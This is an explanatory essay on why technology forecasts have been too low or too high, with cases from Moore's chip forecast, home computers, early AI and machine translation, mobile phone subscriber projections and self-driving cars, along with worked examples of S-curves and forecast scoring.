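# Why technology forecasts miss in both directions: computers, mobile phones, self-driving cars and AI

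## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can miss

Gordon Moore, research director at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that integrated circuits would lead to home computers, "automatic controls for automobiles" and "personal portable communications equipment". An integrated circuit packs many electronic components onto one piece of silicon, and the idea was then about six years old.

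Ready-built home computers went on sale in 1977, twelve years after the article. Motorola's first handheld mobile phone reached customers around 1984, after about nineteen years. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, after fifty-five years. But "automatic controls" could also have meant features such as electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a skid. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, a federal standard has required it on all new light vehicles since model year 2011.

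Technology forecasters try to predict what machines will be able to do, what they will cost and how many people will use them. They often underestimated how soon home computers and portable phones would arrive or how widely they would spread, but were mostly too optimistic about self-driving cars. These opposite errors are surprising because all these products relied on cheaper and denser chips, and many of the people who got them wrong knew the technology well. Part of the explanation is that forecasters were predicting different kinds of things.

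### Capability, cost, first sale, adoption

A forecast may be about capability, cost, first sale or adoption, and people switch between these without noticing. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone can buy it. Cost is the money needed to make one unit or provide one ride. First sale is the date on which an ordinary customer can first buy the product. Adoption is the number or share of people or firms using it.

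The economist Shane Greenstein uses digital music as an example in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026). Suppose someone in 1998 had forecast that within three years people would send songs over the internet in small files, and that record companies would by then earn most of their money that way. The forecast would have been right about capability. MP3 compression shrank the files while keeping the sound acceptable, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them. But the forecast would have been badly wrong about sales, because record companies had no licensing agreements for the new medium, no workable way to charge and little incentive to find one. Subscription streaming became their main business only in the 2010s. The four things can also arrive out of order, as when tens of millions of people took up file sharing before there was much digital music they could buy legally.

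The same gap appears whenever someone predicts a date for mass use from a demonstration. If a car completes a test route without help, we know it can drive that route in that weather, but not what a ride would cost or who would pay for it.

### Constant-percentage growth and the S-curve

A forecast of adoption usually depends on an assumption about growth. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year has a fixed doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the yearly growth as a fraction. That is about 7.3 years at 10 percent growth, two years at 41 percent and one year at 100 percent. Such growth looks small for a long time. If a product is in one home in a thousand and that share doubles every year, it is in about 3 percent of homes after five years and 51 percent after nine. One more doubling would put it in 102 percent of homes, so growth has to slow by the tenth year.

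Adoption therefore tends to follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off near saturation. The standard formula for it is the logistic function:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here N(t) is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, m is the moment when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r sets how steep the curve is. Long before m, the exponential term is so much larger than the 1 beside it that the formula is roughly K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt), which is growth at a constant percentage rate. K appears only multiplied by e^(−rm), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives almost the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. Forecasters of a new product have only early data, so it is hard for them to tell which curve they are on.

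Take a product with 1,000 users that at first roughly doubles its users every year, and try three ceilings:

| Year | Ceiling 100,000 | Ceiling 1 million | Ceiling 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,980 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3,990 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 7,480 | 7,940 | 7,990 |
| 10 | 91,200 | 506,000 | 929,000 |
| 15 | 99,700 | 970,000 | 7,660,000 |

In year three the lowest and highest curves differ by about 6 percent, and early sales figures are rarely accurate enough to show that difference. Even this gap disappears if r can vary a little. With initial growth of 105 percent a year instead of 100, the ceiling of 100,000 gives 2,030, 4,070 and 8,000 users in the first three years, which is indistinguishable in practice from exact doubling. By year fifteen the highest curve is 77 times the lowest.

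Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling separately from the curve, by judging who would want the product and at what price. The often-quoted forecast of 900,000 American mobile phones by 2000 depended on such a judgement. The same early data can also produce errors in both directions. Suppose the true ceiling is one million. A forecaster who sees about 4,000 new users in year three and draws a straight line will expect about 36,000 users in year ten, too few by a factor of 14. Another who assumes that the doubling continues will expect 33 million in year fifteen, too many by a factor of 34. Real adoption is also less smooth than the formula, because prices fall in steps and the ceiling moves as the product changes.

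### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast fairly, a reader needs a date, a quantity, a stated probability, and wording exact enough that two people would agree on whether the event had happened. Old technology forecasts usually lack at least one of these. Moore put no dates on home computers, car controls or portable phones, so nobody can call those predictions early or late. But he also predicted that a chip would have 65,000 components by 1975, and Intel's *Moore's Law* compares that figure with 65,536 in a memory chip of that year.

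In a review of old predictions about AI, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes two from a 1957 talk by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess prediction has a date and a fairly clear event, and it failed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years late, and strictly speaking it never held the title. The music prediction is much harder to mark because it doesn't specify how many critics must accept the piece or whether they should know that a computer wrote it.

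In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", given that it happened within a certain period. That is 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. A range is better than a single year, and Good's formula also treats the error as a ratio, which helps because being five years late is a worse miss on a five-year forecast than on a fifty-year one. But the formula doesn't include how likely Good thought the range was to be right, and "really useful" could mean many things.

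Probabilities matter because a single miss is weak evidence against a cautious forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that driverless taxis will run in ten cities by a certain date, a rival gives 30 percent, and on that date the taxis run in three. Someone whose 60 percent forecasts are sound should miss four times in ten. The first forecaster gave the miss a probability of 0.4 and the rival gave it 0.7, so it favours the rival by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75 to one, which is too little to change anyone's opinion much. If the first forecaster had said 95 percent, the ratio would have been 0.7/0.05, or 14 to one.

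The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, gives a similar result. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. After the miss, the forecaster who said 60 percent scores 0.36 and the one who said 95 percent scores 0.90. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

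Judging the 60 percent forecaster takes several forecasts. With ten independent ones, bad luck alone would produce three or fewer hits about one time in eighteen, so a result that poor starts to look suspicious. But independence is hard to get. Ten predictions about self-driving cars that all rest on one belief about how fast the software improves will tend to fail together, so they count for little more than one. For many of the driverless-car dates they missed, companies gave only a year and no probability, so a scorer has to guess how sure they were.

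Wording causes particular trouble with cars, because "self-driving" can describe very different machines. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation. The level names below come from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the human roles from *Levels of Automation* by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and the examples from PAVE's handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

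| Level | SAE name | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives, with warnings or momentary help | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drives and watches the road while the system steers or controls speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Drives and watches the road while the system steers and controls speed | Lane centering plus adaptive cruise control |
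| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Takes over when the system asks | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Rides, within a limited area or set of conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Rides, on all roads and in all conditions | Same as Level 4, but everywhere |

The main change comes between Level 2 and Level 3, where the system takes over watching the road from the driver. In everyday use, "driver assistance" covers both Level 1 and Level 2, because the human driver stays responsible at both. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. Stability control doesn't count as driving automation under the scheme because it acts only for an instant.

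SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) says the levels imply "no particular order of market introduction", and in the United States Level 4 taxis were carrying the public before any carmaker sold a Level 3 car. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, notes concerns about their clarity, but they are still much clearer than "self-driving". A forecast of "self-driving cars by 2020" came true if Level 2 counts, came true in parts of one metropolitan area if it meant Level 4 taxis, and failed if it meant Level 5.

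### Amara's law

The best-known saying about forecasts that miss in both directions is Amara's law: people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara (1925–2007) was for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. Nobody seems to know when he first said it. *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (Boing Boing, 2008), an obituary by a colleague, gives the usual wording without a date, while *Amara's Law* (Futility Closet, 2026) dates it to 1978. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, thought the first version was probably in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. The writer Matt Ridley prints Saffo's recollection below a newspaper column, *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Saffo adds that vaguer forms of the idea go back to the early 1900s, and that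 Amara regarded it as an observation more than a law.

Greenstein offers an economic reason for each half. In the short run, technologists overlook dull obstacles such as purchasing rules, compatibility checks, staff training and users' habits. For example, VideaHealth makes software that finds cavities in dental X-rays, but better detection alone had not sold it. The company won dentists over after it learned that they liked coloured overlays, which they could show to patients reluctant to have a tooth filled. In the long run, thousands of firms copy, fail and adjust, and their changes build on one another in ways that no single planner could have foreseen. Greenstein attributes both errors to looking at the technology and ignoring the economy around it. This explanation is plausible and fits the gap between capability and adoption, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate how many years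 the obstacles will last.

Without dates the law can't be tested, because a technology that has disappointed for five years, or even twenty, can be said to be still in its short run. Some versions name years, but they conflict. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, whom Futility Closet also quotes, repeated a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Bill Gates, in a 1996 passage that the quotation site WIST (2023) reproduces, made the same contrast between two years and ten. Ridley thinks people expect too much in the first ten years and too little in the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. So Licklider and Gates would expect a typical ten-year forecast to be too low, while Ridley would expect it to be too high.

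Ridley's choice of examples is also a problem. They include steam locomotives, electricity and the internet, all of which succeeded. A technology that faded away never had a long run in which anyone could underestimate it. One example also fits the pattern poorly. Ridley quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Ridley presents this as the kind of mistake people make after the early excitement has died down, but in 1998 the dot-com boom still had about two years to run.

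Ridley does give dates for self-driving cars. Writing around 2017, Ridley expected that in about 2027 there would be many reports that the cars had fallen short of the forecasts and that there were more driving jobs than ever. By about 2037, autonomous vehicles would be "popping up everywhere".

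## Computers, from the 1965 chip forecast to the home

Moore's prediction of 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 rested on five data points. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through figures for 1959 to 1964 in an internal Fairchild paper and extended it about ten years. The April 1965 magazine article was an edited version of that paper.

### From five points to 65,000 components

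The line showed the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one costs less. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, so beyond some size the cost per component rises again. Moore wrote that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, though he called the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

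Moore's series starts with a single transistor in 1959, and sixteen yearly doublings give 2^16, or 65,536 components, by 1975. Ten doublings from the 50 components of 1965 give a similar 51,200. Moore also used cost curves to estimate that the cheapest size in 1970 would be about 1,000 components. That is a factor of 20 in five years, or one doubling every 14 months, and the same pace would have led to only 20,000 components by 1975. The article's famous number comes from yearly doubling, which gives about three times as many components after ten years as the cost-curve pace.

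Moore also checked whether such a chip could be built. With the manufacturing tolerances of 1965, transistors could sit two thousandths of an inch apart. That allows a quarter of a million per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, and the silicon wafers of the time were an inch or more across. Heat looked manageable because a flat chip can cool through its surface. Raising the share of chips that worked required no new science, and in Moore's words "only the engineering effort is needed". These checks were important to the forecast because a line through five points can't reveal a physical limit further along.

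The 1975 memory chip matches the forecast only loosely. Moore's follow-up paper, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), uses a 16,384-bit memory chip for that year, which agrees with Intel's count of 65,536 only if each bit takes four components. The chip was also one of the most complex on sale, whereas the forecast was for the number of components per chip that would make each component cheapest. But when a quantity doubles every year, being wrong by a factor of two puts a forecast off by only one year.

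### The slower doubling after 1975

In the 1975 paper, Moore, by then at Intel, split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips and finer lines together accounted for a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface on gaps and connections.

| Source of growth | Increase, 1959–1975 | Number of doublings | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
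|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | Same rate for several years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | Same rate in the near future |
| Cleverer design | about 100-fold | 6.7 | At most another 4-fold |
| All together | about 65,000-fold | 16 | One doubling every two years by about 1980 |

Little empty surface remained on the chips, so the gains from clever design had to end. Without them, the other two sources of growth provide 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the new rate might be about one doubling every two years. According to the Computer History Museum, the rate also changed because the newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

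The two-year rate has lasted far longer than Moore claimed it would. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) puts the actual pace over 40 years at one doubling about every 24 months, and notes that Moore denied ever having said the often-quoted 18 months. A rough comparison of two Intel chips gives a similar rate. A Pentium had nearly 5 million transistors in 1995, according to the Computer History Museum, and a high-end server chip had 4.3 billion, according to a MacSurfer column from about 2015. That is almost ten doublings in twenty years, though comparing a desktop chip with a server chip slightly overstates the growth. In Intel's *Press Kit*, executive Ann Kelleher is confident of maintaining Moore's law "for the next decade or longer", though this is partly a promise because Intel sells chips.

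### Why this quantity could be forecast

Chip density had several sources of growth. When clever layouts stopped helping, larger chips and finer lines kept the total rising, but more slowly. A forecast that depends on one invention has no other source of progress if that invention is late.

Each generation of chips also had buyers. In 1965 the armed forces and the Apollo moon programme were already using integrated circuits because the circuits were small and reliable, and most commercial computer makers were designing machines that used them or had begun producing some. A chip with 100 components was worth buying even though one with 1,000 would be better, so sales of each generation could help pay for the next.

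Then companies began planning around the forecast. The Computer History Museum calls it a "self-fulfilling prophecy", and Intel's *Moore's Law* describes it as a commitment rather than a force of nature. In the 1990s the American chip industry began publishing roadmaps based on that commitment, and industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later joined. The roadmaps listed the line widths and other specifications that chips would need in each future year, and marked those that nobody yet knew how to achieve. Equipment makers could therefore start work years before anyone had designed the chips that would need their machines, and a chip maker that fell behind had to assume that its rivals would be on schedule.

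Other parts of the same computers improved at different rates. The Computer History Museum's *2015* explains that hard disks improved much more slowly in speed than in other ways because a disk has to spin and an arm has to move across it.

Even people close to the hardware could miss this trend after it had been measured and published. In 1972, seven years after Moore's article, Gordon Bell, who designed computers at Digital Equipment Corporation, told an audience at MIT that chips would improve for six more years and then level off. He revisited the prediction in a talk that Denning published in *Talking Back to the Machine*, explaining that an engineer on a three-year product cycle can see only two products ahead. A panel of experts that the US Navy's supply command consulted in 1969 expected magnetic cores, tiny rings that each stored one bit, to remain in production as computer memory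 at the end of the 1970s, but semiconductor memory replaced them during the decade. The panel also predicted that punch-card readers would peak at 1,500 cards a minute in 1974, when faster ones were already on sale.

### How many computers anyone would want

Forecasters of demand had no such trend to work from. Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) reports that no speech or document supports the quotation and that its earliest known appearance is from 1986. Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Watson, also doubts it, according to Bott's *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005). The number may come from 1953, when IBM told shareholders that it had expected five orders for its new 701 computer from a sales trip but got eighteen.

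There is better evidence for a similar view in Britain. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) quotes a 1969 lecture by Lord Bowden, who joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950. Bowden described a conversation with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who thought that three machines, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. Bowden was speaking almost two decades after the conversation, but he said Hartree used to tell the story at his own expense.

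IBM's planners were also too pessimistic, though less so. Around 1950 they thought they could find customers for thirty machines of the type that became the 701, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*. When production cost more than expected, IBM doubled the rent, and customers still paid. By 1962 IBM had delivered nearly 2,000 of a smaller model, the 650, according to the IBM archive's FAQ on Ardent Tool.

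The forecasts set the limit on demand too low. Hartree seems to have counted the scientific calculations that people already wanted done, but office work was a much bigger market than physics. The elder Watson at first thought that giant computers had nothing to do with IBM's punch-card machines, but IBM's 650 computer sold to punch-card customers who didn't want to jump straight to a large computer.

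This pessimism did not last. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises a study by the marketing researchers Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho of forecasts published from the mid-1940s to 1964. Forecasts were too low in the 1940s, wildly optimistic for most of the 1950s and realistic from 1958. The optimists of the 1950s escaped ridicule only because sales also soared. On this evidence, the usual story that experts failed to foresee the rise of computers is true only of the years before 1950, when hardly anyone could buy one.

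### Computers in American homes

By the late 1960s experts could describe the home computer fairly well but could not say when it would arrive. Ware (1967), in *The Computer in Your Future*, expected small, cheap and easy-to-use computers, and thought a single cable might carry telephone calls, video, newspapers and computing into each home. Ware also expected computers to accept ordinary language, which took far longer than the rest. Moore had hedged in 1965, writing "home computers" and then adding "or at least terminals connected to a central computer". According to Bell, the head of his company, Ken Olsen, forecast that home computers would not find a market. Olsen said so in 1977, the same year ready-built ones went on sale. Bell had by then been studying colleagues' use of computers at home for about ten years.

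Once home computers were on sale, forecasts became numerical and swung between extremes. *Personal computers in 1990* (Juliussen, 1984) gave projections from the market research firm Future Computing, which expected American spending on home computers and their software to grow from $2.5 billion in 1983 to nearly $14 billion in 1990, or about 28 percent a year. The firm expected home banking, electronic mail and videotex, a way of reading pages of text over a telephone line, to make a computer a necessity by then. Months later, *The Home Computer Revolution* (D'Ignazio, 1985) described a backlash in which commentators dismissed that revolution as a fluke because computers were still too difficult, finicky and expensive. In October 1991, the same year the World Wide Web became public, Amara's former colleague Paul Saffo suggested that the personal computer, like the early motor car, might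 have changed what people expected more than how they lived. The passage is in Elon University's collection of predictions.

Meanwhile, the US Census Bureau was asking households whether they owned a computer. *Access Denied* (Kominski and Newburger, 1999) gives the results for 1984 to 1997. The figure for 2000 comes from a census release on the US government's International Information Programs site, and the figure for 2015 comes from infoDOCKET's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2018).

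| Survey | Households with a computer | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| October 1984 | 7.9% | |
| October 1989 | 14.4% | 13% |
| October 1993 | 22.8% | 12% |
| October 1997 | 36.6% | 13% |
| August 2000 | 51% | 12% |
| 2015 | 79% | 3% |

Later figures are higher partly because the definition of a computer changed. In 2016 a different survey, which counted smartphones as computers, found one in 89 percent of households. By 2021 that share was 95 percent, but only 81 percent had a desktop or laptop, according to the U.S. Census Bureau.

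From 1984 to 2000, the share of homes with a computer grew at an almost constant 12 or 13 percent a year. Extending the 1984 to 1989 growth rate would have predicted 53 percent for August 2000, two points above the actual figure. The early rise of one or two percentage points a year looked like failure to commentators in 1985 and 1991, but the same percentage growth was adding five points a year by the end of the 1990s. The method fails once the S-curve levels off, giving more than 300 percent for 2015, and nobody could have told from the two survey results available in 1989 when that would happen.

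Computer ownership grew more slowly than chips improved, taking about six years to double while chips went through three doublings. Price was one reason. Even in 1997, fewer than one in four households with incomes below $35,000 had a computer. Many people also first used computers outside the home. About a quarter of workers used one in their job in 1984, and about half did in 1997.

Predicting when people would use home computers for particular tasks was harder than predicting when they would own them. Future Computing was right that people would want electronic mail and home banking, but it was about ten years early. In 1997 only 22 percent of adults used the internet anywhere. By August 2000 more than four in five households with a computer were online. These uses spread through the internet, which the firm's forecast didn't include.

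### Machines that would think and translate

Forecasters of machine intelligence in the same decades made much larger errors, nearly always by being too optimistic. The best known is Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Open Philanthropy traces the sentence to 1960. People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in the book *The Shape of Automation*, but the online guide *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* indicates that the book reissued earlier lectures. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 if counted from the book, and machines were nowhere near that capable in either year.

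In context, Simon's sentence is only about what machines could do, which he separated from what it would pay to use them for. He thought people would keep an economic advantage in some manual work, in operating things like earth-moving equipment on rough ground, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. He therefore did not expect a world without jobs, but his forecast of what machines could do was still wrong.

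In the 1957 talk that contained the chess prediction, written with Allen Newell, Simon said that machines that "think", "learn" and "create" already existed, as Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) recounts. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was also optimistic. He wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But when researchers surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 27 percent expected human-level machines within twenty years, while 42 percent thought they would take more than fifty.

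A 1961 panel discussion, which Open Philanthropy also quotes, shows where the two sides disagreed. Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it were just given more memory. On that view, the hardware was nearly good enough and the programs would follow. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was almost certain that components would shrink enormously within a decade. He was right, but he did not use that forecast to predict when machines would become intelligent. He suspected that recognising patterns or translating languages would need a different type of computer, which might be very hard to invent. In 1963 he added that even with ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the neurons in a brain, nobody would know how to connect them.

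On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a 701 computer translating Russian sentences into English. According to Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, the dictionary held 250 word stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and some numerical codes. The program used the codes to choose which of six rules to apply. The Russian stem "ugl-", for instance, can mean coal or angle, and the program chose by checking the ending that followed. Another rule reversed word order, so that the Russian for "general major" came out as "major general". The team had written the sentences, just over sixty in all, to show patterns that the rules could handle.

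Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that electronic translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating machine on the same timetable, according to a news report reprinted in Hutchins (1994). Newspapers reported an estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. This meant 80 times the vocabulary with only 17 times the rules, and no system of intermediate size existed to test it. The developers described the 701 as "overdesigned" for translation, although the magnetic drum that held its dictionary could store only about 37 kilobytes.

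In 1966, twelve years after the demonstration, an official American committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The US government then stopped funding the work. Shannon had suggested in 1963 that a computer would need some notion of what a text meant to translate it well, and neither six rules nor a hundred supplied that. Speech recognition also took longer than expected. In 1960, after working on it for a year, Bell judged that the problem would take twenty years to solve, and later decided that it had taken forty.

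Moore's trend could help predict when a product would arrive only if someone knew roughly how much computing it needed. An engineer could estimate this for a simple home computer and work out when the parts would be cheap enough, but not what families would do with it. Nobody knew the amount needed for translation or general intelligence to within a factor of a million. A phone from 2015 was about 2.9 million times as fast as Minsky's 704, and it still didn't have the general intelligence he had imagined. If computing power doubles every two years, a millionfold error in the computing required moves the predicted date by forty years, even if the chip forecast is perfect.

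## Mobile phones and the forecasts that were too low

The companies planning mobile phone networks in the early 1980s knew that their product worked, unlike the people who had promised translating machines. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, had developed the cellular system. It divides a region into small areas, each with its own transmitter, so that many calls can share the same radio frequencies. According to Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, the technology was ready in the early 1970s. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, could not decide which companies should run it, and Hausman estimates that this delayed service by seven to ten years. Service opened in Chicago in October 1983, when the main uncertainty was how many people would pay for it.

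### The forecast of 900,000 users

The most frequently quoted forecast of mobile phone use is 900,000 by the year 2000, but sources disagree about who made it and whether it covered the United States or the whole world. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* credits the consultancy McKinsey, working for AT&T in 1980, and applies the number to American subscribers. The newsletter So What? also credits McKinsey but applies the number to the whole world. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing around 1994, attribute it to Bell Labs and apply it to American users. Hausman mentions a similar AT&T prediction of about 1 million subscribers in 1999, without giving a source.

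The most specific account is Covell's company history *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*. In 1981 Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company in Washington State, came across an AT&T filing with the FCC that projected 900,000 cellular subscribers in the United States by the start of the next century. Covell doesn't quote the filing, but a historian could look for it, whereas the McKinsey study is known mainly from retellings. Both stories could be true if AT&T filed figures that its consultants had prepared. The forecast is more likely to have covered the United States than the world, because the FCC was licensing only American networks.

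The evidence for a slightly higher forecast is firmer. RCR Wireless' *25 Years* (2008) quotes Donald Porter, marketing director of the phone company Telephone and Data Systems, who predicted in early 1984 that the American market would pass 2 million subscribers by the end of the century. The prediction seemed boastful at the time.

CTIA (2009), the American wireless industry's association, estimates that there were 109,478,031 subscribers in December 2000, about 122 times the forecast of 900,000 and 55 times Porter's figure. The industry had passed 900,000 in the second half of 1987, thirteen years before the forecast date. CTIA's first count, in January 1985, was 91,600. Reaching 900,000 by the end of 2000 would have required growth of about 15 percent a year, but the actual rate was 56 percent. Compounded over sixteen years, that difference produces the 122-fold error.

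When the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the company's cellular licences went to the regional telephone companies. Gregson, in *Breaking Ma Bell*, calls the reasons "urban legend" and gives three competing versions: AT&T believed the low forecasts, which is the usual story; it gave up the licences to strengthen its position elsewhere; or it expected the government not to let it keep them. Michael Altschul, who worked on the government's case, recalled that the settlement didn't mention cellular. When a reporter asked about it at the press conference, AT&T's executives conferred and then announced that the regional companies would get it.

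McCaw read the same 900,000 figure as a reason to enter the business. At the $97 a month that the average customer paid in late 1987, that many subscribers would bring in about a billion dollars a year, so the forecast, though far too low, didn't by itself show that the business was a bad one. McCaw used AT&T's data to project cash flows for bankers, who accepted cellular licences as collateral for loans. In the early 1980s a licence cost about $4.50 for each person in its area. By 1989 McCaw was paying $350 per person for a rival's licences, and in 1994 AT&T bought McCaw's company for $11.5 billion.

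### Two sets of forecasts from the 1990s

*Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996) collects forecasts that the trade press published around 1991 and 1992. They help show whether forecasters as a group were too pessimistic, which a single famous forecast can't do. Tim Kelly was head of operations analysis at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The table below adds what happened by 2000. GSM is the digital standard that European networks adopted in the early 1990s.

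| Forecast from 1991–92 | Predicted | When Kelly wrote | By the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM subscribers in Europe by 1995 (BIS Strategic Decisions) | 1.9 million | Over 7 million by mid-1995 | |
| Mobile subscribers in Europe by 2000 (EMCI, ETCO, PA Consulting) | 11.5, 16 and 20 million | Over 19 million by mid-1995 | About 290 million |
| Mobile subscribers worldwide by 2000 (Motorola) | 100 million | Probably over 75 million by end of 1995 | About 740 million |
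| Yearly growth (Economic Services) | 15% | 48.8% from 1991 to 1995 | 52% from 1995 to 2000 |

Kelly picked these forecasts to show how wrong the profession had been, so they may be worse than average. But he also listed five forecasts for 2000 that had appeared in 1995, when nobody could know how they would turn out. ITU's *Mobile on the Eve of 3G* (2001) gives over 725 million subscribers at the start of 2001. Later that year the agency raised its figure to about 740 million, which the comparison below uses.

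| Forecaster, 1995 | Subscribers worldwide in 2000 | Yearly growth this implied | Actual number divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 million | 24.0% | 3.7 |
| MTA-EMCI | 246 million | 28.3% | 3.0 |
| ITU | 260 million | 29.5% | 2.8 |
| AT&T | 300 million | 32.7% | 2.5 |
| Ericsson | 350 million | 36.1% | 2.1 |
| Actual | about 740 million | 52% | |

All five forecasts looked only five years ahead, yet they were too low by a factor of two to almost four. MTA-EMCI left out one newer type of digital service, which explains a little of its error. The errors look smaller when measured in time. The world passed Motorola's 200 million in late 1997 and Ericsson's 350 million in early 1999, so these forecasts were about two to three years behind.

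The forecast was too low partly because nobody knew how many subscribers there already were. The ITU's forecast of 260 million implies a starting point of about 71 million at the end of 1995, but the agency later put that year's total at 91 million. The forecast fell short by a factor of 2.8, which is the product of two errors. The low starting point accounts for a factor of 1.3, and the remaining factor of 2.2 came from assuming growth of 29.5 percent a year when the actual rate was 52 percent.

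These forecasters had good reason to know that earlier forecasts had been too low. Motorola doubled its forecast for 2000 from 100 million subscribers to 200 million, but it had updated its starting point and kept almost the same growth rate. The old forecast implied growth of about 23 percent a year from the 16 million subscribers of 1991, and the new one used a rate of 24 percent. BIS Strategic Decisions, whose GSM forecast had been too low by a factor of more than three, was just as cautious in July 1995. It expected growth of 24.4 percent a year and 197 million subscribers in 2000, according to RCR Wireless' *Countries Allowing Competition Fuel Worldwide Cellular Growth*.

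Forecasts for the United States were also too low. When the American cellular industry turned ten in 1993, analysts joked about the old forecasts and then predicted 25 million subscribers by 1997, according to RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999). There were 55 million at the end of 1997. Sheth and Sisodia, who had called the 900,000 forecast a wild underestimate, thought the usual prediction of well over 100 million subscribers worldwide by 1998 was conservative. The total that year was over 300 million. The White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* (2000) cited a July estimate that the world would have over 600 million subscribers by that December. The number rose from about 490 million at the start of the year to about 740 million at the end.

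At least one forecast made in 1995 was right. In an article that year, TFI, an American technology forecasting firm, called 400 million to 800 million subscribers by the end of 2000 plausible. The range was wide, and the reasoning was only partly correct. TFI expected wireless networks to supply fixed telephone service in poor countries, because they cost less than half as much to build as copper or fibre lines. Many people in those countries did get their first telephone from a wireless network, but it was usually a mobile. Still, TFI had looked beyond existing customers to people who had no telephone.

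### Why growth sped up again

Kelly attributes the errors mainly to subscriber growth slowing and then speeding up again. American growth fell from 100 percent in 1986 to 43 percent in 1991, which looked like an ordinary S-curve nearing its ceiling. It then stopped falling, and in 1994 it was 51 percent. The ITU's yearly totals show worldwide growth of about 44 percent in 1992 and more than 60 percent in both 1994 and 1995. The forecasts in Kelly's first table were made at the bottom of this dip.

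The standard S-curve formula would have made the forecasts worse. Fitted to American growth in 1986 and 1991, it gives a ceiling of about 13 million subscribers, or one American in twenty. CTIA's count passed 13 million in June 1993. Fitting the curve this way means assuming that growth slowed because most people who wanted a phone already had one, but many others were waiting for a cheaper phone or a network with room for them.

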